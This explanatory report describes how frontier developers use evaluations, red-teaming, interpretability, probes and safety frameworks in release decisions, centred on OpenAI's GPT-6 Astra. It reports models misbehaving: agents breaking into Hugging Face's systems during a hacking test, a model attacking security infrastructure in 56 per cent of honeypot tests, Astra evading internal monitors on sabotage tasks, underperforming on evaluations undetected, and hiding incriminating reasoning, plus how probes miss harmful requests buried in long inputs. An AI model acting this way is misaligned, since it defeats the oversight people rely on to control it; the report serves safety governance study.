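# How safety and evaluation tools are adopted into frontier AI deployment decisions

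## Release decisions, safety tools and degrees of use

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model before they release it. Their release decision determines whether staff or customers can use the model, which of them get access, and what safeguards are in place to reduce risk, such as a filter for harmful requests. Researchers inside and outside these companies build tools that could inform this decision, including tests of a model's capabilities and behavior and methods for examining its internal computation. Some of these tools have delayed or changed releases, while others, as far as outsiders can tell, have only produced figures for published tables.

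### From training to general release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a convenient model to follow because the company published dated accounts of several stages before the launch. Readers cannot independently verify most of the internal steps these accounts describe.

Training produces a series of checkpoints, saved copies of the model that staff can test long before there is a product. OpenAI first halted part of Astra's development during training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not among them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It held back larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for longer,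 and restarted a large one on 28 August. In a post on the security of its research environments, OpenAI describes a more selective stop in which staff reviewed research workloads one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, while others had to change first.

After several days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. Critical is a threshold in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds. A model reaches this threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Because of this finding, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

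Astra also had to pass what OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists as "blocking alignment evaluations", and then go through a period of restricted use, before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. Developers rarely disclose even this much about internal use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that far less is publicly known about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on external release, although the most advanced systems often run inside the company first.

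Customers got the model in steps too. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards lowered the risk enough for release. Two days later a limited set of organisations got access, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the strongest hacking capabilities. Someone can refuse at each step, as OpenAI did with the successor model. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

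A developer can also delay a model before training begins. Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, the first phase of training, from November 2026 to January, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the training delay.

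After general release, the developer can still narrow access or withdraw the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before a developer decides, so a model does not move through these stages in a straight line. In every case above, the company itself chose to stop. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block commercial releases as well as internal training or deployment.

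### The kinds of tool

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattack and biology. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and Astra scored 100 per cent. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

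Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a "honeypot" test. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation, in a simulated environment, and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The models ran without their production safeguards, so the 56 per cent figure does not estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. Astra's zero is also limited evidence, and six days after launch OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. One difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

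In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model, typically with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its refusals. OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks it has found and tries them again on later models. On its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of such a gap can come from how the tests were made. For one set in the system card, attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. Half of the prompts in that set came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, which reduces the risk that Astra did well only because it had learned an attacker's habits. Ziosi and colleagues note that red-teaming depends on the skill of the attackers and regularly misses failures that appear after deployment, so a clean result is weak evidence.

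Interpretability methods study a model's internal computation instead of only its output. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that occurs when a model lies, then check whether it also appears when the model gives an innocent-looking answer. A pre-release assessment that uses a model's internals is called a white-box assessment. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In Astra's system card, it reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. This is a reason to use white-box assessments, and OpenAI concluded that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

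Classifiers and probes can run in the finished product. A classifier sorts text or actions into categories such as permitted and suspect. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. OpenAI added activation classifiers against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. For Astra, OpenAI also runs classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If they flag a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

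An evaluation produces a finding about the model that the people deciding on the release can use or ignore, while a production classifier checks every request for as long as the product runs, and the developer pays for each check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says its monitoring has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. When a developer argues that a dangerous model is fit for release because of its classifiers, as OpenAI did for Astra, tests of those classifiers become evidence for the release. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes OpenAI running such tests in October 2026, when it tried its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors.

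### Four degrees of use

A tool's degree of use is how much it counts in a release decision. A tool is *run* when someone at the developer applies it to the model. It is *reported* when the result goes into a document for people other than those who ran it. It is *weighed* when the people deciding on the release see the result and could decide differently because of it. It is *binding* when a rule adopted beforehand determines what must happen given the result.

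The same test result can fall under any of the four degrees of use. Suppose a developer writes a test of 200 office tasks. In each, a notice forbids the model to open a folder that holds a file that would make the task easier. A new model opens the folder in 24 tasks, or 12 per cent. Its predecessor did so in 3 per cent.

| Degree | What happens to the 12 per cent | What would show it to an outsider |
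|---|---|---|
| Run | It stays on the research team's dashboard. Nobody who approves the release sees it. | A paper or statement by staff that they use the test |
| Reported | The safety team prints it in a table beside the predecessor's 3 per cent. | The table |
| Weighed | Executives discuss it, and choose between a delay, a narrower release and going ahead. | A dated memo, a stated reason that names the test, or testimony from someone present |
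| Binding | A rule from the previous year bars general release above 5 per cent. The model goes back for more training. | The rule, published before the result, and a record that the company obeyed it |

If the new model had scored 1 per cent, all four companies would have released it and an outsider would have seen no difference between them. An outsider can distinguish the degrees of use only when a result is unwelcome, and not always then, since executives can weigh the 12 per cent seriously and still go ahead. A release that goes ahead unchanged is therefore poor evidence that the test had no influence on the decision.

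In practice, binding rules leave more room for judgement than the 5 per cent rule does. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development and before release, so the classification is binding, but no single test decides it. OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the company based its conclusion on benchmarks and on attacks that experts had the model attempt against a hardened browser and operating system. The perfect ExploitBench score was one part of the evidence that people weighed. A test can also be binding at one stage and carry less weight at the next. Alignment evaluations could block Astra's internal use, but that does not show how much they counted in the decision to sell it.

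### What the public record can show

Most public evidence about these tools comes from system cards, the reports on tests and results that developers publish with their models. Astra's system card covers subjects including training data, internal deployment, harmful requests, jailbreaks and alignment. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists system cards among the existing requirements of California and New York law, and proposes that developers also publish regular reports on their overall risk posture.

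A result in a system card proves that someone ran the test and that the company chose to report it. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei concedes in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. NPR found that developers can give few details of how they reached their results. A developer may also report a result for reasons unrelated to the release decision, such as a legal duty or a flattering comparison with the previous model.

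Publishing unfavorable results does not show whether they affected a release decision either. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, and that it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI wrote that it takes the trend seriously and is still investigating, but it released the model. Readers cannot tell from this whether the finding narrowed the release or whether anyone argued for a delay because of it.

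A system card is also a poor record of what the decision makers saw. OpenAI has revised Astra's card several times since launch. On 22 September it corrected the scores for one evaluation, HealthBench, because staff had misconfigured the original run. The people who approved the release on 3 September may have seen the incorrect scores or a different set.

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August is better evidence that evaluations carry weight in decisions, because the company gave a date and named evaluations and expert assessments as the reason for a pause. Even so, outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the tests and how much from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI connected the two-week training pause with the break-in and also cited its assessment of Astra, but it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's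 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Press reports sometimes reveal internal safety concerns and who heard them, which evaluation results can't show. Bloomberg Businessweek described a message that Amodei received days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saying that senior safety staff feared that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone create bioweapons. The report shows that the concern reached the chief executive, but such accounts depend on what insiders choose to tell. An outsider with standing access would be a more consistent source. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed giving evaluators employee-like access to each frontier developer so that they could verify its safety practices.

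In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends in part on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Willingness is enough for a test result to be weighed in the decision, but the result is binding only if developers are required to act on it. How a tool moves from being run to being weighed to being binding is an open question, and the answer probably differs by step. A test's designer may get it run by persuading a single engineer with spare computing time. To have the result weighed, the designer needs the attention of people with the authority to delay a launch, while delay is still possible. To make it binding, those people have to give up some of their discretion before they know what the test will find.

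## How a test result becomes a release decision

Developers that limit their own discretion in advance do so through a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and in September of that year Anthropic became the first company to pilot it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eleven other companies have followed, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

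Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same process. Staff run the tests, compare the results with a threshold and write up the evidence. An adviser or committee reviews it, executives decide, and a board oversees the decision or hears about it afterwards. The companies differ most in who can refuse a release.

### Anthropic

Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. Under the last of these, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff compare models with four thresholds. The first covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds of these weapons. The third, for misalignment, covers models that people rely on so heavily,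 and give so much access, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth, for automated R&D, covers models that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed it up, and for now Anthropic assesses this only for AI research.

Anthropic's specialists collect the results in a Risk Report, which covers every public model and some internal ones. The company must publish one every three to six months. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages and described an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A new release does not need its own Risk Report. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis at release only if it judges the new model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has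 already publicly analysed.

Colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the draft report. The draft and their criticism then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over that post in October 2024. The two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any release or further development that depends on it. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

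Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies' models already create.

Amodei and the officer also have to consider benefits, because each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic devoted part of its first report, in February 2026, to the benefits of its own work as a frontier company. Amodei and the officer can therefore approve a release for strategic reasons despite a worrying test result.

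In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. By May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed interim measures when the required safeguards were not ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company gave up its commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

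Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated R&D threshold. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The company says it may also pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to. Executives at Anthropic therefore now weigh most test results as evidence, and few results are binding.

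### OpenAI

The roles described here come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That version has two capability thresholds. When OpenAI introduced them, it said a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. The framework requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model, and to have them for a Critical model even if the company has no plans to release it.

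OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from across the company, reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group in April 2025. Its leadership rotates on one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, so someone else may chair it now. Who prepares the group's evidence is disputed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this.

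The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee, chaired by computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a release (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. He also attends board meetings of OpenAI's commercial arm as a non-voting observer, according to Raj (2026) in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

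OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a newer procedure. A model moves from research to employee use and then to outside customers, and must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions must reach either body.

OpenAI's limits, like Anthropic's, depend partly on rivals. Before April 2025, the company had said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that its update that month left open the release of a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts were split over the changes, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by Californian and European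 law, and includes some internal uses as well as external releases.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is less specific about who approves a release. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", and staff run early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one. In the February 2025 version, since revised, an alert leads to a response plan that a corporate governance body must approve. The company named its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of such bodies. If a model has reached a critical level, such a body must also find the safety case adequate before general release. Because the councils are named only as examples, an outsider can't tell which one would decide in a given case, or which individual would be accountable for the decision.

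| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the roles | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025; since revised |
| Who recommends | In-house specialists, who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group; Sandhini Agarwal chaired it in April 2025 | No single role named |
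| Who decides | Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan, appointed October 2024) | OpenAI leadership, under chief executive Sam Altman | A governance body, for example one of three councils |
| Who can overrule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is required only when the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release; Zico Kolter became chair in 2024 | No separate body named |

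### From Astra's scores to a release

One example of these steps is OpenAI's determination on the cyber capability of GPT-6 Astra, reported in the model's system card. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but this sets only a lower bound on its ability, since it might have shown more on a harder test.

Staff then had to compare the results with the definition of Critical, which concerns unknown flaws, whereas ExploitBench starts from known ones. The two new flaws Astra found in V8 and the attacks that experts had it attempt come closer to the definition. They still cover only a small sample of the world's critical systems, so someone had to judge how far the results would generalise.

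OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had concluded only that it could not rule out Critical capability. Under that wording, uncertainty is enough to trigger the stricter rules, so the burden of proof falls on the claim that the model is safe.

OpenAI responded by pausing some internal work and extending its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

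By 1 September OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to a finding that Astra met the threshold. To release the model, it then had to judge its safeguards sufficient, which required different evidence, such as the cyber jailbreak tests, the product's classifiers and the limits on access. The framework doesn't specify a refusal rate at which a risk counts as sufficiently low. Readers can follow fairly well how Astra's scores led to the Critical rating, but they largely have to trust OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

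### Thresholds without a cut-off

Anthropic's rules used to be more mechanical. Its 2023 policy required it to specify evaluations in advance, for its board to approve. The policy also set a safety margin, a sixfold increase in effective computing power, so that a model should trigger a test well before it became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both rules with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one, and that nobody could yet predict with confidence how large the margin should be.

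Since version 3.0, the standard has been a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge whether such arguments are adequate.

The automated R&D threshold looks more exact because it contains numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years of progress happening in one, and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective computing power by 9. Progress at double speed would then multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in one year.

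To apply this, staff have to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without much help from AI, and then decide whether automation explains the difference. In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace constant. The earlier wording had left this case open. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue, whereas it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That reasoning is coherent, but the company narrowed the definition at a time when it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also both propose changes to the policy and apply it. The board has to approve each change, and Anthropic publishes every one with an explanation.

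### Tests that models have outgrown

A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Once models score near the top, the test is "saturated" and can no longer rule the ability out. A high score doesn't show that a model has the ability either, because success at short, well-defined tasks may not carry over to months of open-ended research.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy at the time set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. According to the model's system card, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed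 the threshold, but Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Researchers who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that no benchmark measures. But the sample was only 16 people, they all work for the company that wants to release the model, and they had to predict what better tools could do. Anthropic partly made up for these limits by preparing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised at the previous model's launch to do for every clearly more capable successor. If the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the policy would have required a written case on the risks of misaligned goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic therefore did much of this written work without settling whether the threshold applied.

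By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated too (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company kept its rating of the automated R&D risk at "low", though with less confidence than before. It said that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). The speed of the work is only indirect evidence about the threshold, since researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily make twice the progress. If Anthropic's estimate is right, its models are probably still below the threshold, but outsiders can't check the estimate because it depends on how the same work would have gone without AI.

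### Before and after safeguards

Staff can test a model with its safeguards switched off or on. Testing with them off shows roughly what someone could do with a stolen copy, or after getting past every filter, while testing with them on shows what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. If decision makers see only the second result, they can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is blocking it.

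Under OpenAI's framework, a model's capability determines whether it is rated High or Critical, and the Safety Advisory Group then separately assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Anthropic's Risk Reports likewise cover both what a model can do and the risk that remains after the company's protections. A strong capability result therefore doesn't block a release by itself, but it makes the release depend on safeguards. The developer then needs evidence that those safeguards work and are running.

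In 2026, Anthropic discovered a gap in its safeguard classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report and raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", ai.rud.is reports. Anyone who relied on the classifiers when approving a release during those months had wrong information about the safeguards, even if the tests of the model itself were accurate.

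### Safety cases before training continues

Under a threshold rule, work continues unless a test turns up something alarming, whereas with a safety case the developer must show that the work is safe before continuing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

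OpenAI wants to apply the idea during training, before there is a model to deploy. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. 卜 describes the procedure in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The document has to cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. A second employee then writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond.

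The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. A run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI makes the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and includes safety in performance reviews.

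The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports on OpenAI guidelines, some of which would make particular test results binding. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set levels at which this blocks further work. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and a model that passes review under them still needs separate approval before employees or customers can use it.

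OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi writes that the full list would be far better than current practice. But he doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because it enumerates risks and so leaves out any that nobody thought of.

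In November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements the same month with four outside assessors, whose examinations of alignment and safeguards would complement these cases. OpenAI has since proposed extending the principle to the whole industry, so that developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of shared thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and what a developer must do to pass.

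### Whether advisers can stop a release

Critics object that most of these bodies only advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release, but management can go ahead anyway. The vetoes in the safety-case guidelines are stronger, but the people who hold them are senior managers. Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a model is not concentrated at one level of management.

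A New York Times investigation, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, shows what can happen when employees raise a warning without the authority to enforce it. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI later admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Times had seen the messages, so its account is stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection. However, the report doesn't mention a recommendation from the advisory group, so it doesn't show that management overrode the group.

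OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but needs to move faster on security. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, so management does sometimes listen. This doesn't show what would happen if management disagreed with its advisers, because executives publicly supported the decision, which Altman described as a matter of normal course.

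Anthropic's structure is less exposed to this objection in one respect, because the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve decisions, not just advise on them. But the officer is a member of staff, and when Kaplan took the post he was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. For an ordinary release, the board and the trust receive the decision after the executives have made it. Anthropic relies on other people being able to see how the decision was made. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, the trust can request an outside review, and about once a year a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

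OpenAI's board committee has the authority to delay a release. To use that authority, its members have to learn of a problem before launch, and much of what they know comes from the management they oversee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the committee's newest member, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the rest of the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

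## What a tool must satisfy before a developer runs it

Tests can inform executives' decisions and monitors can protect the public only if developers run the tests and build the monitors into their products. Many published tools are never used this way. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, he said that the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care whether a technique works on a problem that matters to them, what side effects it has, how much it adds to the cost of running the model, and how much work it takes to implement.

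Nanda's account is based on his team's attempts to get techniques into Google's products, so it reflects one insider's experience at one company. It is fairly consistent with what Google and Anthropic have published about their probes.

### Nanda's four criteria

A technique that works can still fail the first criterion if it solves a problem nobody with influence over the product worries about. Nanda said that people in machine learning tend to fix problems they can already see and distrust predictions about future ones. He thinks safety frameworks help because setting a threshold makes a future danger feel more urgent. When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google DeepMind's early warning for offensive hacking skills, there was "a lot of energy and interest" in preparing safeguards before they were strictly needed.

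Nanda says academic researchers often overlook side effects. A monitor that blocks requests for help with cybercrime must rarely block normal use, and papers often don't check this. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because they rarely have access to a developer's real traffic.

The cost of running a tool ranges from almost nothing, for adding examples to a model's fine-tuning data, to very high, for having a large language model examine every request.

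Nanda thinks people often forget how much work it takes to implement a technique. His example was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had turned up that concept in its internal activity. If Google wanted to turn up "be ethical" in Gemini the same way, the extra arithmetic would be tiny, but engineers would have to insert it into a long chain of matrix multiplications that colleagues have carefully tuned for speed.

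Many teams share the code that serves the model. If a tool adds a step to that code, each team would have to check whether the step affects its own product, and some would resist because even checking takes time. A classifier that reads only the model's text meets less resistance because it can run as a separate program, which engineers can change or switch off without touching the model. A new model architecture meets the most resistance, since both the people who train the model and those who serve it must agree to it.

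A probe leaves the model's computation unchanged, but the serving code has to pass it activations that would otherwise be discarded. Nanda advises researchers to bring finished code, which busy engineers accept more readily than a request to write it, and to find allies who have their own reasons for wanting the technique.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Side effects matter so much because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and uses a probe that catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The probe would flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones a day, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false.

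The developer can send all of these requests to a slower, more accurate check instead of refusing them. Suppose this second check catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests it sees and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 9,999,900 | 100 |
| Flagged by the probe | about 10,000 | 90 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 100 | about 86 |

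Nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct, and the expensive second check has run on only about 0.1 per cent of the traffic. The two stages together miss about 14 harmful requests. If the second check had run alone on all the traffic, it would have missed only 5, but it would also have flagged about 100,000 harmless requests.

This calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on flagged requests as on others. But the harmless requests that a probe flags are likely to be difficult ones, such as a security engineer's question about how a past attack worked, and the second check may flag them too. If it flagged 10 per cent of them, about 1,000 harmless requests a day would still be flagged.

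### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind researchers, including Nanda, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks at a fraction of the cost of a language-model classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems they ran into when they tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

As Gemini processes a prompt, it produces a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. The probe takes these lists from one layer near the middle. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the token a score. It then averages the scores over the whole prompt, and if the average is above a threshold, the prompt counts as an attack. Gemini computes the numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own.

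The team trained its probes on short prompts and on conversations, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. In the long attacks, a harmful request appeared before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. The linear probe missed 99 per cent of these attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88 per cent.

Averaging scores over every token in a prompt dilutes the signal from a harmful request. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score 0. The average is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but about 0.0002 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which is too low for any useful threshold to catch.

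Training on long inputs solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for so many long inputs don't fit in the training chips' memory. The researchers therefore changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, so a short harmful passage counts no matter how much code surrounds it. This probe missed only 3 per cent of the long attacks, although it was trained without long inputs.

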